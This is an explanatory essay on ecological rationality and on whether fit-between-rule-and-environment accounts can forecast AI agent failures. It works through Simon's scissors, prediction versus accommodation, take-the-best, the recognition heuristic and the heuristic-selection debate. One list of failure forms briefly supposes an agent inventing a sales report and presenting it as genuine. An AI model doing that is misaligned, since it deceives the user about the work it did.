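# Can ecological accounts of AI behaviour predict failures, or only explain them afterwards?

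## What an ecological explanation is, and what it would have to predict

Ecological rationality is the view that a simple decision rule is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. Psychologists developed the view in the 1990s to explain how people decide well with little time and incomplete information. An ecological explanation attributes a decision's success or failure to how well the rule fits the environment. Similarly, an AI system's success or failure at a task can be explained by how well the habits it picked up in training suit that task. Critics doubt that the approach can predict anything, because almost any failure can be called a poor fit once it has happened.

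### Simon's scissors

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a decision maker who knows every option and can compute the best one. Simon wanted to replace this with a decision maker who has the information and computing power that organisms really have, a project that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to a 1955 paper. *Invariants of Human Behavior* (Simon, 1990) gave the project its best-known image by comparing what shapes behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the actor's computational ability, and nobody can explain the behaviour by studying only one of them.

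Simon had made a related claim about an ant in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*. The ant's behaviour over time looks complex, but Simon proposed that the ant is simple and that most of the complexity comes from the ground it crosses. He called this an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by seeing whether a few simple properties attributed to the ant can account for its behaviour in that environment or similar ones.

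Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin turned the image into a research programme. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) matches the programme's two halves to the two blades. One half studies the adaptive toolbox, the set of heuristics available to a person. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The other half works out in which environment structures a given heuristic will succeed and in which it will fail. These structures are the measurable features of a task setting on which the heuristic's success depends, such as how reliable each piece of information is. *The Ecological Rationality of Situations* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2020) expresses the whole programme as an equation, B = f(AT, E), meaning that behaviour is a function of the adaptive toolbox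 and the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer adapted it from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote in 1936 that behaviour depends on person and environment but left open how to measure either. They improved on his version by replacing "person" with precise models of heuristics.

For example, a fielder can catch a ball using the gaze heuristic, which is much simpler than computing the landing point from the wind and the ball's speed, angle and spin. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. If the ball is at height h above eye level, and the point beneath it is a horizontal distance d from the fielder, the angle of gaze θ satisfies tan θ = h/d, so a constant θ keeps d proportional to h. At 45 degrees, d is 20 metres when h is 20 metres, and 5 metres when h is 5 metres. When h reaches zero, so does d,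 and the fielder meets the ball without having calculated where it would land.

This rule works only if the ball is on its way down, the player keeps it in sight, and the player is fast enough to hold the angle. An observer can check these conditions before the catch. If the ball is still climbing, the rule can send the player the wrong way, because d must grow as h grows. The rule also implies that a player who follows it will reach the ball while still running, whereas a player who had computed the landing point could run there and wait.

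These predictions are conditional. They take the form "if the player uses this heuristic in this environment, the player will fail on these cases", and they don't establish whether a given player uses the heuristic. The process that determines which heuristic someone uses on a given occasion is called strategy selection. Todd and Gigerenzer conceded in 2007 that it was an open question how people recognise the kind of environment they are in and then choose a suitable heuristic, and the programme's critics have challenged it on this point.

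### Carrying the idea over to AI

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further by rewarding good answers or finished tasks. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is an outside program, such as a search engine, a calendar or a command line. The agent uses it through an interface, which consists of the names, descriptions and call formats that the developer has set up. The training environment is the data, tasks, tools and rewards that developers used to train the model.

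Each part of the human account has a counterpart in AI models. Training corresponds to evolution and learning in people, and the model's learned rules correspond to heuristics. A new tool or a renamed command changes the environment, and the old rules may or may not suit the new one.

Simon would probably not have objected to the transfer. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein print letters in which he refused to call the comparison of mind and computer a metaphor. He regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, just as differential equations are theories in physics. But people wrote the rules in his programs, so anyone could find them by reading the code. A language model is produced by training, which adjusts billions of numbers, and researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour, or from the numbers themselves, whether it follows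 rules at all.

The analogy is loose in other places too. People ignore information partly because looking for it takes time and effort. A language model receives its whole input at once, so if it ignores part of that input, there must be another reason, for instance that one feature happened to be enough to earn the reward in training. A model's habits also need not be adaptations to the tasks on which developers rewarded it, because it can pick them up earlier from text that people wrote about their own work, in settings the model never encountered.

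An ecological explanation also depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its environment. Simon warned that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism's skin, since an organism has to take its own top speed or memory limits as given. The line is harder to draw for an AI agent, because its standing instructions, its notes from earlier steps and the cap on its number of steps could go on either side, and moving them can change what the explanation means. Developers can also change the model and its environment at the same time, by releasing a retrained model with a new set of tools. Anyone who attributes a failure to the changed environment then has to show that the model's rules stayed the same.

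### One account for opposite failures

Critics worry that ecological explanations are easy to construct after a failure. In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to download a monthly sales report. The download command no longer exists, so every call returns the same error, but the agent sends the command forty times and runs out of steps. An ecological explanation would be that tools in the training environment often failed briefly and then recovered, so the agent learned to keep retrying.

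Now suppose the agent had sent the command once, read the error and given up, even though its list of tools included a replacement command. We could explain this just as easily by saying that the agent learned to save steps because training cut off every task after a fixed number of them.

Either story could be true, but the person telling it chose the rule, the relevant feature of the training environment and the relevant feature of the new one after seeing what the agent did. With those three choices open, the ecological account gives no reason to expect forty calls rather than one. It only redescribes the failure, because it would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well. By Bayes's rule, an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if they assign it different probabilities. If the ecological account and a guess made without any theory both assign a probability of one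 half to "keeps retrying", then watching the agent retry leaves the odds unchanged.

Checking the training environment is of limited help. If the developer's records show that the tools were unreliable, they may well show step limits too. Both pressures would then have been real, but they would have encouraged opposite behaviours, and the account would still have to explain why one had the stronger effect.

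Explanations based on ecological rationality can be circular. As a first approximation, Todd and Gigerenzer call a decision ecologically rational when it comes from using a heuristic in a setting where that heuristic typically leads to a good outcome. If the bad outcome is the only sign of a bad fit, then "the agent failed because its rule did not fit the environment" means little more than "the agent failed". The gaze heuristic avoids this problem because an observer can see that the ball is still rising, and therefore that the heuristic does not fit, before anyone misses the ball. An ecological account of an agent would also need to describe the environment independently of the result.

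Psychologists have faced the same temptation in rational analysis, a neighbouring method that explains behaviour as the best solution to a problem set by the environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's behaviour departs from the supposed solution, one customary response is to change the problem by adding an intermediate step, substituting another goal or altering the constraints. Any one of these changes may be correct, but a theorist who can always make another never has to accept that the theory has failed.

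### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit a known result, and prediction when the theory implies a result that nobody used to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the long dispute over whether prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does.

Karl Popper complained that Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain any event in their domain, since their followers could always adjust the explanation afterwards. He held that a scientific theory must rule something out. He called a conjecture ad hoc if its author introduces it to explain one difficulty and nobody can test it independently. The story about unreliable tools is ad hoc in this sense as long as the retrying is the only evidence for it.

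Imre Lakatos was more lenient. He held that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members keep and a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they adjust when results go against them. These adjustments are legitimate so long as each new version of the theory predicts some new and unexpected fact. By this standard, the ecological programme may keep its core claim, that behaviour reflects the fit between rule and environment, despite any number of surprising results, provided that each claim it adds about training predicts something nobody has yet observed.

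John Maynard Keynes, however, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds behind it, and that these account for its extra credibility. In an example from Colin Howson, someone draws k tickets, with replacement, from an urn of black and white tickets, finds that r of them are black, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to r/k. For large k the data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them. Deborah Mayo made the same point with a class's average test score. An average computed from the scores is bound to fit them, but it is still good evidence because a false average could not have fitted them.

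The urn differs from the sales report because everyone accepts in advance how drawing tickets works, and the data only have to fix one missing number. John Worrall generalised this. When a result is used to set a theory's free parameter, it supports the completed theory only if there is separate evidence for the theory's core. A convinced ecological theorist may infer from forty retries that the training tools were unreliable, but the retries give a doubter no reason to become an ecological theorist. A fact known before a theory was proposed can still support it. Fielders caught balls on the run long before anyone wrote down the gaze heuristic, and the observation still supports the rule because it follows from the rule without any adjustment.

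A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher gives one reason to prefer a forecast to an explanation made afterwards. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another correctly predicts all 99 beforehand, then predicts the hundredth. The second person's guess deserves far more trust, because the chance of getting 99 calls right by luck is (1/2)^99, so a reliable method is the better explanation. In *Prediction Accommodation and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Maher credits Simon with recognising in 1955 that the fact that a result was predicted can itself be part of the evidence.

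Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give an answer that suits the present case better. Data contain noise. A theory with enough adjustable parts can follow the noise as well as the pattern, which is overfitting, and it will then do badly on new data. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this. Their guard is a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict:

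score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Suppose an agent meets a dead command in each of ten runs. It keeps retrying in eight of them and gives up in two.

- A coin-toss model has no parameters and gives every outcome a probability of one half. Its score is 10 × ln(1/2), about −6.9.
- A model with one adjustable tendency to retry, set at 0.8, fits better (about −5.0). It pays 1 for its parameter and scores about −6.0.
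- An account with a separate story for each run fits perfectly, at 0, and pays 10. It scores −10, worse than the coin.

Akaike's result holds for large samples, so ten runs only illustrate how the penalty works. Still, they show the problem with explaining failures one at a time. Each explanation looks excellent, but together the explanations forecast worse than chance. Cognitive scientists know this problem from their own models. Pitt and Myung warn in *When a good fit can be bad* that a model can fit closely because of properties that have nothing to do with the mental process it is meant to capture.

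Hitchcock and Sober argue that whether prediction counts for more than accommodation depends on what an outsider can see. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor built her theory on the first part and forecast the rest, while Annie Accommodator had all of it before she began. If an outsider can inspect and score both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if the outsider cannot see the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. Informal explanations of agent failures are close to this second case. They seldom come with a list of their adjustable parts, so nobody can count them, and a successful forecast is the best available sign that the explanation has not overfitted.

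### Four questions for a prediction

An advance prediction is one that its author fixes before the outcome is known and makes specific enough to turn out wrong. It can be specific in several ways, and success in one of them does not carry over to the rest. For the agent with the dead command, a forecaster might answer any of these questions:

1. Will a failure occur? The answer is a yes or no about a stated agent and a stated task.
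2. In which environments? The forecaster sorts settings beforehand into those where the agent will fail and those where it will cope, for example tools that fail for good and tools that recover.
3. In what form? The agent may loop, give up, or invent a sales report and present it as genuine. The last is misbehaviour, an action that breaks a boundary or deceives the user, and a developer has to guard against it differently from a task that merely stays undone.
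4. How often? The answer is a rate, such as six runs in a hundred, with a margin of error.

The first question is the easiest to answer and often the least informative. Almost any agent will fail somewhere in a new setting, so a forecaster who predicts this is unlikely to be wrong. The second and third questions are closest to what the gaze heuristic lets us predict, which is that someone using it will have trouble with rising balls and will run in the wrong direction.

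A rate demands most, as a little arithmetic shows. Write e for an environment and h for a heuristic. The overall chance of failure is the sum, over all environments and heuristics, of

P(e) × P(h | e) × P(failure | h, e).

The forecast multiplies three rates: how often the agent meets a given situation, how often it then uses a particular strategy, and how often that strategy fails there. The third rate is the conditional prediction. The second depends on strategy selection, which Todd and Gigerenzer left open in the case of people. Suppose that 10 per cent of runs involve a dead command, that the agent retries blindly in 60 per cent of those, and that blind retrying on a dead command always fails. Blind retrying on dead commands then causes failures in 6 per cent of all runs. If the second rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the forecast ranges from 0 to 10 per cent of runs, however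 well the forecaster understands retrying.

Each of the four questions can also be answered without a theory, by forecasting that a new agent will fail as often as the last one did, on the same tasks and in the same ways. An ecological forecast deserves credit to the extent that it does better than this baseline. It is most likely to do so when the environment has just changed, because past failures are then a poor guide to new ones.

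## How a known heuristic and a known environment yield a prediction

An ecological account is strongest when it specifies both the steps of the heuristic and the numbers that describe the environment. Psychologists have come closest to this with one kind of task, in which a person judges which of two objects scores higher on some measure, for example which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person does not know the answer but knows some cues, which are yes-or-no facts that point towards a higher score, such as whether a city has a major-league football team.

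### Three rules for the same choice

Take-the-best is a heuristic that decides by a single cue. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it into three steps:

1. Search through the cues in order of their validity.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that one object has it and the other does not.
3. Choose the object that has this cue.

If the two options don't differ on any cue, the person guesses. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers the cue alone would give for pairs that differ on it.

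Tallying is a heuristic that ignores the order of the cues. The person counts how many cues each object has and chooses the object with the higher count. In a weighted sum, each cue has a weight, and the person adds up the weights of the cues each object has and chooses the object with the higher total. Statisticians usually find the weights by multiple regression, which picks those that best fit a set of known cases.

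Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, applied such rules to the question of which of two American cities has the higher homelessness rate, using six cues for 50 cities. The most valid cue was rent control, at 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and New Orleans did not, so a person using take-the-best looks no further and correctly chooses Los Angeles. The same person wrongly chooses New York over Chicago, because only New York had rent control, but Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million inhabitants and New York had 5,024. Tallying also leads to New York, by five cues to four. Anyone with the rule and the table of cues can work out these answers, including the mistake, without watching anyone decide.

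### When one cue outweighs the rest

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, of the Berlin group, found a condition under which take-the-best and the weighted sum always agree. Put the cues in the order in which take-the-best searches them, and suppose that the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on decline in the same order. The weights are noncompensatory if each is at least as large as the sum of all the later ones:

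wᵢ ≥ wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₘ, where m is the number of cues.

To prove this, let cue i be the first cue that discriminates between the two objects. The objects tie on every earlier cue, so those weights cancel. The object with cue i leads by wᵢ, and the other object can gain at most the sum of the later weights. Under the condition, that sum is less than wᵢ, so the object with cue i has the higher total. If wᵢ equals the sum, the weighted totals can tie while take-the-best still produces a choice, which is why Gigerenzer and colleagues require each weight to be strictly larger than the sum of the later ones.

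In an invented example, someone judges which of two cities has the larger population using three cues: whether each city is a state capital, has an airport and has a university. City A is a capital with no airport or university. City B has an airport and a university but is not a capital. In this example, the weighted sum of the cues gives the correct answer.

| Rule | Weights 8, 4, 2 | Weights 4, 3, 2 |
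|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, by 8 to 6 | B, by 5 to 4 |
| Take-the-best | A | A |
| Tallying | B | B |

The weights 8, 4 and 2 are noncompensatory, since 8 exceeds 4 + 2 and 4 exceeds 2, so take-the-best is right about this pair and every other. The weights 4, 3 and 2 are not, since 4 is less than 3 + 2, and we can list in advance the pairs that take-the-best gets wrong. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight different profiles and so 28 pairs of different profiles. Take-the-best gives the wrong answer for exactly one of them, the pair in the table. We can also predict that the person will err by overrating the capital.

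Take-the-best can still be the better choice overall when the condition is broken. With the weights 4, 3 and 2, tallying never picks the wrong city, but it produces a tie in six of the 28 pairs, for instance when one city has only an airport and the other only a university. Guessing in those six pairs gives about three errors, while take-the-best makes one error across all 28. Showing that a rule misfits its environment therefore does not show that another rule would do better there.

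How often take-the-best fails depends on which pairs come up. If all 28 are equally common, it fails in about 4 per cent of choices. If half of all questions compare a capital that has neither of the other two features with a non-capital that has both, it fails in half of all choices. In *Made to Measure*, Bullock and Todd give the example of two professors who advise students on job offers. One is right about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of universities and the other about 70 per cent, but students may do better with the less accurate professor if the other's mistakes fall on the most common or most important choices. A description of the environment therefore has to include how common and how important each choice is, as well as the weights.

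Only some real environments meet the noncompensatory condition. Gigerenzer and colleagues found it in four of 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. Other conditions let a forecaster make predictions about more environments. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite one that requires only the cues' validities, provided the cues are independent given the true answer. A cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v). If the odds of every cue exceed the product of the odds of all the later cues, no rule using those cues can beat take-the-best. Validities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 give odds of 9, 3 and 1.5, which meet the condition because 9 exceeds 4.5, the product of the other two, and 3 exceeds 1.5. Validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 give odds of 4, 3 and about 2.3, which fail it because 4 is less than 7, the product of the other two.

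The number of cues also matters. Telling N objects apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues, so eight objects need three. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than this. Martignon and Hoffrage showed, by counting cases exhaustively, that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most scarce environments of fewer than 1,000 objects. At the other extreme, tallying would make no mistakes if a person had every possible imperfect cue, because correct cues would outnumber wrong ones in each comparison.

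### When knowing less should help

The recognition heuristic is simpler still. If a person recognises one of two objects and not the other, they infer that the recognised object has the higher value. This works where recognition correlates with the value being judged. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain in *Models of Ecological Rationality* how this correlation can arise for something nobody can observe directly, such as a university's endowment. Rich universities appear in newspapers more often, and readers come to recognise the names they see often. A researcher can count newspaper mentions before testing anyone, and so can describe the environment without looking at how well people do. The heuristic also fails predictably. If people know a place because it is unusually small, someone using the heuristic will still judge it to be larger than a place they don't recognise.

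Goldstein and Gigerenzer derived a formula for how accurate such a person will be. Suppose that there are N objects, that the person recognises n of them, and that a test covers every possible pair. The expected share of correct answers is

f(n) = r(n) × α + g(n) × ½ + k(n) × β

where

- r(n) = 2n(N − n) / (N(N − 1)) is the share of pairs in which the person recognises one object, and α, the recognition validity, is how often the recognised object really is the higher.
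- g(n) = (N − n)(N − n − 1) / (N(N − 1)) is the share in which the person recognises neither and guesses.
- k(n) = n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)) is the share in which the person recognises both and uses other knowledge, which is right with probability β, the knowledge validity.

Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, works through a case with ten objects, and therefore 45 pairs, where recognition gives the right answer 80% of the time (α = 0.8) and knowledge 60% of the time (β = 0.6). A person who recognises all ten objects uses knowledge on every pair and is expected to get 27 right. A person who recognises only six has to guess on 6 pairs, uses recognition on 24 and uses knowledge on 15. Their expected score is 3 + 19.2 + 9 = 31.2, the highest for any number of recognised objects. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect because the person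 who knows less does better.

The effect follows whenever α is greater than β. If someone who recognises all N objects forgets one, the N − 1 pairs that include it are decided by recognition instead of knowledge, so the expected number of correct answers changes by (N − 1)(α − β). In Lee's case, the gain is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 pairs. If α is no greater than β, forgetting can never help, because every pair is at least as likely to be answered correctly using knowledge. *The less-is-more effect* (Katsikopoulos, 2010) therefore states the condition as "if and only if". This result assumes that memory is perfect and that α and β stay the same however many objects a person recognises.

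This prediction is surprising, and few rival theories make it. Some of the evidence supports it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. One question put to so few people is weak evidence. In a larger experiment, 22 students in Chicago compared German cities, and in the pairs where they could use the heuristic, 90 per cent of their choices agreed with it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer then shortened the test one city at a time, from the 30 largest German cities down to two, and used the formula to predict whether the average score would rise or fall at each step. The formula was right for 26 of the 28 changes. They calculated these predictions after collecting the answers, and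 the shortened tests overlapped heavily, so the 28 results are not independent. But they fitted no parameter to the scores, so they had no room to adjust the formula to match them.

Tests of the effect itself have had mixed results. Katsikopoulos reviews several. In one, groups of German students who recognised fewer American cities beat groups who recognised more in five of seven comparisons, by 4 percentage points on average. In another, football experts correctly forecast 77 per cent of the results of 16 international matches, while laypeople forecast 65 per cent. Katsikopoulos thinks that all of these tests have methodological flaws, and also calculates that the effect should be small. Across a wide range of assumed values, it averaged only one or two percentage points where it occurred, so a modest-sized experiment could easily miss it.

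The prediction failed in Lee's own experiment, in which 225 students compared cities in four countries and reported which ones they recognised. When they recognised only one city of a pair, they chose it ten times as often as the other. These choices were 74 per cent accurate, against 64 per cent when they recognised both cities, so α appeared to exceed β. Yet students who recognised a moderate number of cities did not outscore those who recognised many. The data supported a steady rise in accuracy with recognition at least 15 times more strongly than a curve that rises and then falls.

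The two findings are compatible because the recognition validity was not constant. Recognition was a better guide for people who knew almost none or almost all of the cities than for those who knew a middling number. The formula's mathematics was sound, but its condition of constant validity was false, and Lee could check that condition separately from the students' scores. Imperfect memory also changes the prediction. Katsikopoulos works out a case in which recognition and knowledge would be equally accurate if memory were perfect, but the model predicts a less-is-more effect because people fail to recognise some objects they have encountered.

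### Why ignoring information can pay

The formulas so far assume that the person already knows the order of the cues or how reliable recognition is. A real person has to learn these from a limited number of cases. In the 20 data sets mentioned earlier, researchers fitted each rule to half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best predicted the second half better, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

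Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Many people who each learn from a different sample of the same environment will give different answers. Bias is the distance between their average answer and the truth, variance is how widely their answers scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A flexible rule can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it tends to overfit, so its variance is high. A simple rule can have more bias and still make smaller errors because its variance is lower.

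Suppose that a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving noise aside, a rule's error is its squared bias plus its variance, so the errors are 5 and 9, and the simple rule is more accurate. If both rules get four times as much data and this cuts each variance to a quarter, the errors become 4.25 and 2.25, and the flexible rule is more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same tradeoff with 30 noisy artificial temperature readings generated from a cubic curve. A quadratic curve predicted new readings better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve could match the cubic.

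A forecast about a heuristic therefore has to include how much the learner has seen as well as what the environment is like. Simple rules should do relatively well when observations are few and noisy. This predicts the direction of a difference between rules, whereas the noncompensatory condition identifies individual cases.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also found that take-the-best does not always predict best in a noncompensatory environment. They compared it with a more laborious version that re-estimates each cue's validity after taking account of the cues already searched. Take-the-best had no bias in either of two artificial environments. It predicted worse than the laborious version in the one with unrelated cues and a noncompensatory pattern, and better in the one where the cues overlapped heavily. Variance accounted for almost the whole difference both times. Gigerenzer and colleagues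 had concluded that no linear model can predict better than take-the-best where the weights are noncompensatory, but this is safe to assume only when the cue order is right, and a person who estimates the order from a small sample may get it wrong.

The bias-variance argument came after the result it explains. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that the Berlin group expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than regression. When they asked audiences at talks to guess, experienced decision theorists expected it to trail by 5 to 10 percentage points, and nobody expected it to win. The argument gained independent support when researchers applied it to new comparisons. An earlier study had found that neural networks and other complex methods overtook take-the-best once the training sample was large. Brighton noticed that the study had partly tested the methods on their own training data,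 which favours methods that overfit. When tested only on new data, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

### A map of rules and environments

A heuristic that wins on 20 data sets may still lose on the next one. In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, the decision researchers Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) tried to replace demonstrations on individual data sets with a general calculation. They considered choices between two options based on three cues, in environments where the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of the cues. For each environment, they used statistical theory to calculate how often a given rule would be right and how serious its errors would be, then checked the theory with simulations.

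They compared five rules, which differ in what a person must know to use them well:

- The weighted sum requires the exact weights, and the model allows for people who apply them inconsistently.
- Equal weighting, which is tallying extended to cues that vary by degree, requires no knowledge of the weights.
- Take-the-best requires the order of the cues.
- A confirmation rule, which stops when two cues favour the same option, requires neither weights nor order.
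- A single-cue rule requires only the best cue.

Which heuristic suited an environment best depended on how that environment weighted the cues. When cues overlapped or the outcome was noisy, all the rules performed more alike, so the choice of rule mattered less. The reasonable rules often led to the same choice, disagreeing in 8 to 30 per cent of the cases examined. Those are the only cases that can show which rule a person is using, and the only ones in which one rule fails where another would have succeeded.

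Hogarth and Karelaia also used earlier studies of about 250 judgment tasks to examine how well people carry out a weighted sum in practice. People who tried to weigh everything generally did worse than the appropriate heuristic would have done, unless they were unusually good at applying weights consistently. But this comparison assumes the heuristic is used in the environment that suits it best. A person who relies on heuristics needs to know which one to use when, knowledge that Hogarth and Karelaia call "maps".

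Their map covers environments with three cues in which a weighted sum is ideal. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list further properties that affect how simple rules perform, including the number of options, the spread of possible outcomes and whether the cues relate linearly to the answer. A forecaster can measure all of these before anyone makes a choice. Hertwig and colleagues also want researchers to explain how environments come to have these properties, because a description covers only environments that somebody has already measured.

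Like the predictions from the gaze heuristic, these calculations don't show whether a particular person uses the rule. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) reports that many people consistently follow recognition. *Fast and effective* describes an experiment in which 26 people made quick choices between job candidates, and classifies 59 per cent of them as using a weighted sum and 29 per cent as using take-the-best. Suppose that people divided in the same way over the bare capital and its rival, with the weights 4, 3 and 2, and that the rest used tallying. Then 29 per cent would wrongly choose the capital, which nobody could work out from the weights alone.

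## The objection that nothing says which heuristic will be used

The calculations in the previous section show where a given heuristic succeeds or fails, but not whether anyone will use it there. *Why Heuristics Work* treats that question as part of the descriptive study of the adaptive toolbox. Critics have long considered this study too undeveloped to support predictions.

The dispute became public when Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) summarised their group's 1999 book in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, for a journal that prints other researchers' responses alongside its main articles. Several respondents admired the group's computer simulations but asked how a person comes to use one heuristic rather than another.

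### Which heuristic, and when

Richard Cooper, a psychologist at Birkbeck College, agreed that people must use heuristics of some kind, since nobody has unlimited time. But he objected that the theory didn't state the conditions that prompt each one. For example, the book implied that people use one-reason rules such as take-the-best to choose between two options, and a heuristic that eliminates categories one cue at a time to choose among many, even though either heuristic can handle either task.

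Annika Wallin and Peter Gärdenfors, of Lund University, pointed out that the group had picked examples in which the conditions for each heuristic already held. In other situations, a person has to know when recognition is informative and which cues are relevant. Wallin and Gärdenfors argued that this knowledge, rather than the heuristics themselves, is the core of ecological rationality.

Aidan Feeney, of the University of Durham, argued that choosing a heuristic leads to the same infinite regress that Todd and Gigerenzer had criticised in other theories. In those theories, a person weighs the costs and benefits of looking for more information, so they must also decide how long to spend on the weighing, and so on. Feeney replied that a person who has to choose a heuristic likewise needs a way of choosing it, and then a way of choosing that. A bird that feeds its young by a fixed rule does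 not have this problem. The group's book suggested that people escape the regress because past experience prompts a particular strategy. Feeney answered that people also make decisions for which experience has not prepared them, such as abstract logic puzzles, and that they reason deductively about the same puzzle under some conditions and use misleading heuristics under others.

Todd and Gigerenzer conceded that their book had given little more than a page to how people select a heuristic, but argued that there is often little to select. A heuristic for estimating quantities is no use for choosing between two options, and a person who has no idea which cues are most valid cannot use take-the-best. If several heuristics remain, the person can try them in order of past success. This stops the regress because the person only needs a heuristic that is good enough and never has to calculate which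 is best. Several heuristics also often do about equally well, so the choice may not matter much.

Which heuristic a person uses matters to a forecaster, however, because two heuristics with the same overall accuracy can fail on different cases, and the forecaster wants to know which ones. The person's knowledge doesn't always narrow the choice. Someone who knows the order of the cues can use take-the-best, but can also ignore the order and tally. In the earlier example of the capital with no airport or university, both rules apply and give opposite answers.

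A debate about the recognition heuristic shows how a missing selection rule affects the evidence. Edgar Erdfelder and Martin Brandt, of the University of Bonn, simulated people who use recognition as their first cue even though it is no better than chance, and found that these people did worse the fewer cities they recognised. Todd and Gigerenzer objected that this was like testing winter tyres when there is no snow, because the heuristic is not meant for such an environment. That is a fair reply about what people should do, but to predict what they will do, we would need to know the level of recognition validity at which they stop relying on recognition. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged that nobody had data on this. The cut-off might be a fixed value, such as 0.6 or 0.7, or depend on what else the person knows.

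### A toolbox that can always grow

Cooper also worried that the toolbox has no fixed contents, a problem that even a good selection rule would not solve. If the known heuristics don't fit an experiment's result, a defender can attribute the result to an unidentified heuristic or to a new combination of familiar parts. The Berlin group had made a similar complaint about the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose loosely defined heuristics could explain both why some people ignore how common something is and why others give it too much weight. Cooper thought the same charge applied to the group despite its precise simulations, and called its theory unfalsifiable.

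Todd and Gigerenzer answered that each heuristic is a testable model. For example, if an experimenter sets up the conditions for a less-is-more effect and does not find one, this refutes the hypothesis that the participants use the recognition heuristic in that situation. That is correct, but such a result refutes only a claim about one heuristic in one situation. When Lee's students failed to show the effect, a toolbox theorist could still have said that they were using another heuristic.

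The same set of replies contains an example of what Cooper feared. Shanteau and Thomas, two of the respondents, had simulated choices among three options, each described by two cues. A rule that decides by the better cue agreed with an ideal weighted sum in 90 per cent of choices when the cues tended to rise together, but in only 76 per cent when an option that was good on one cue tended to be bad on the other. Todd and Gigerenzer objected that no rule can beat the weighted sum if success is measured by agreement with it. They also suggested that a person could first eliminate the options with unacceptable trade-offs and then decide by a single cue. As a description of how people choose, this adds a heuristic after a poor result without evidence that anyone uses it, though it may be good advice.

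In 2013, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers offered a statistical answer that penalises a toolbox for all the patterns of data it could have fitted. The probabilities of all possible results must add up to one, so a theory that allows for more results has to assign each a lower probability.

Suppose someone makes ten choices between two options, and take-the-best and tallying give opposite answers each time. There are 1,024 possible sequences of choices. Assume also that people choose against their own rule by mistake one time in ten. The table shows the probability of one exact sequence of choices under each of three theories.

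| Theory | All ten choices fit take-the-best | All ten fit tallying | Five particular choices fit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses take-the-best | 0.35 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000006 |
| Each person keeps to one of the two rules, with equal chances | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.000006 |
| A person may use either rule at any time, with equal chances | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two-rule toolbox loses little by being flexible. The simpler theory does twice as well if the person always follows take-the-best, but the toolbox does far better if the person always tallies. A toolbox of 20 rules that all lead to different choices would lose more, because each rule would start with a probability of one in 20.

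In the last row, nothing determines which heuristic the person uses on a given occasion. Each answer then has a probability of one half, even though both heuristics are precise, and the theory performs best only when the person's choices look like coin tosses.

This method can therefore show whether adding a heuristic is justified, but only if the theorist lists the heuristics before seeing the choices. If they add a rule afterwards, the penalty they calculate for the larger toolbox leaves out all the other rules they would have been willing to add.

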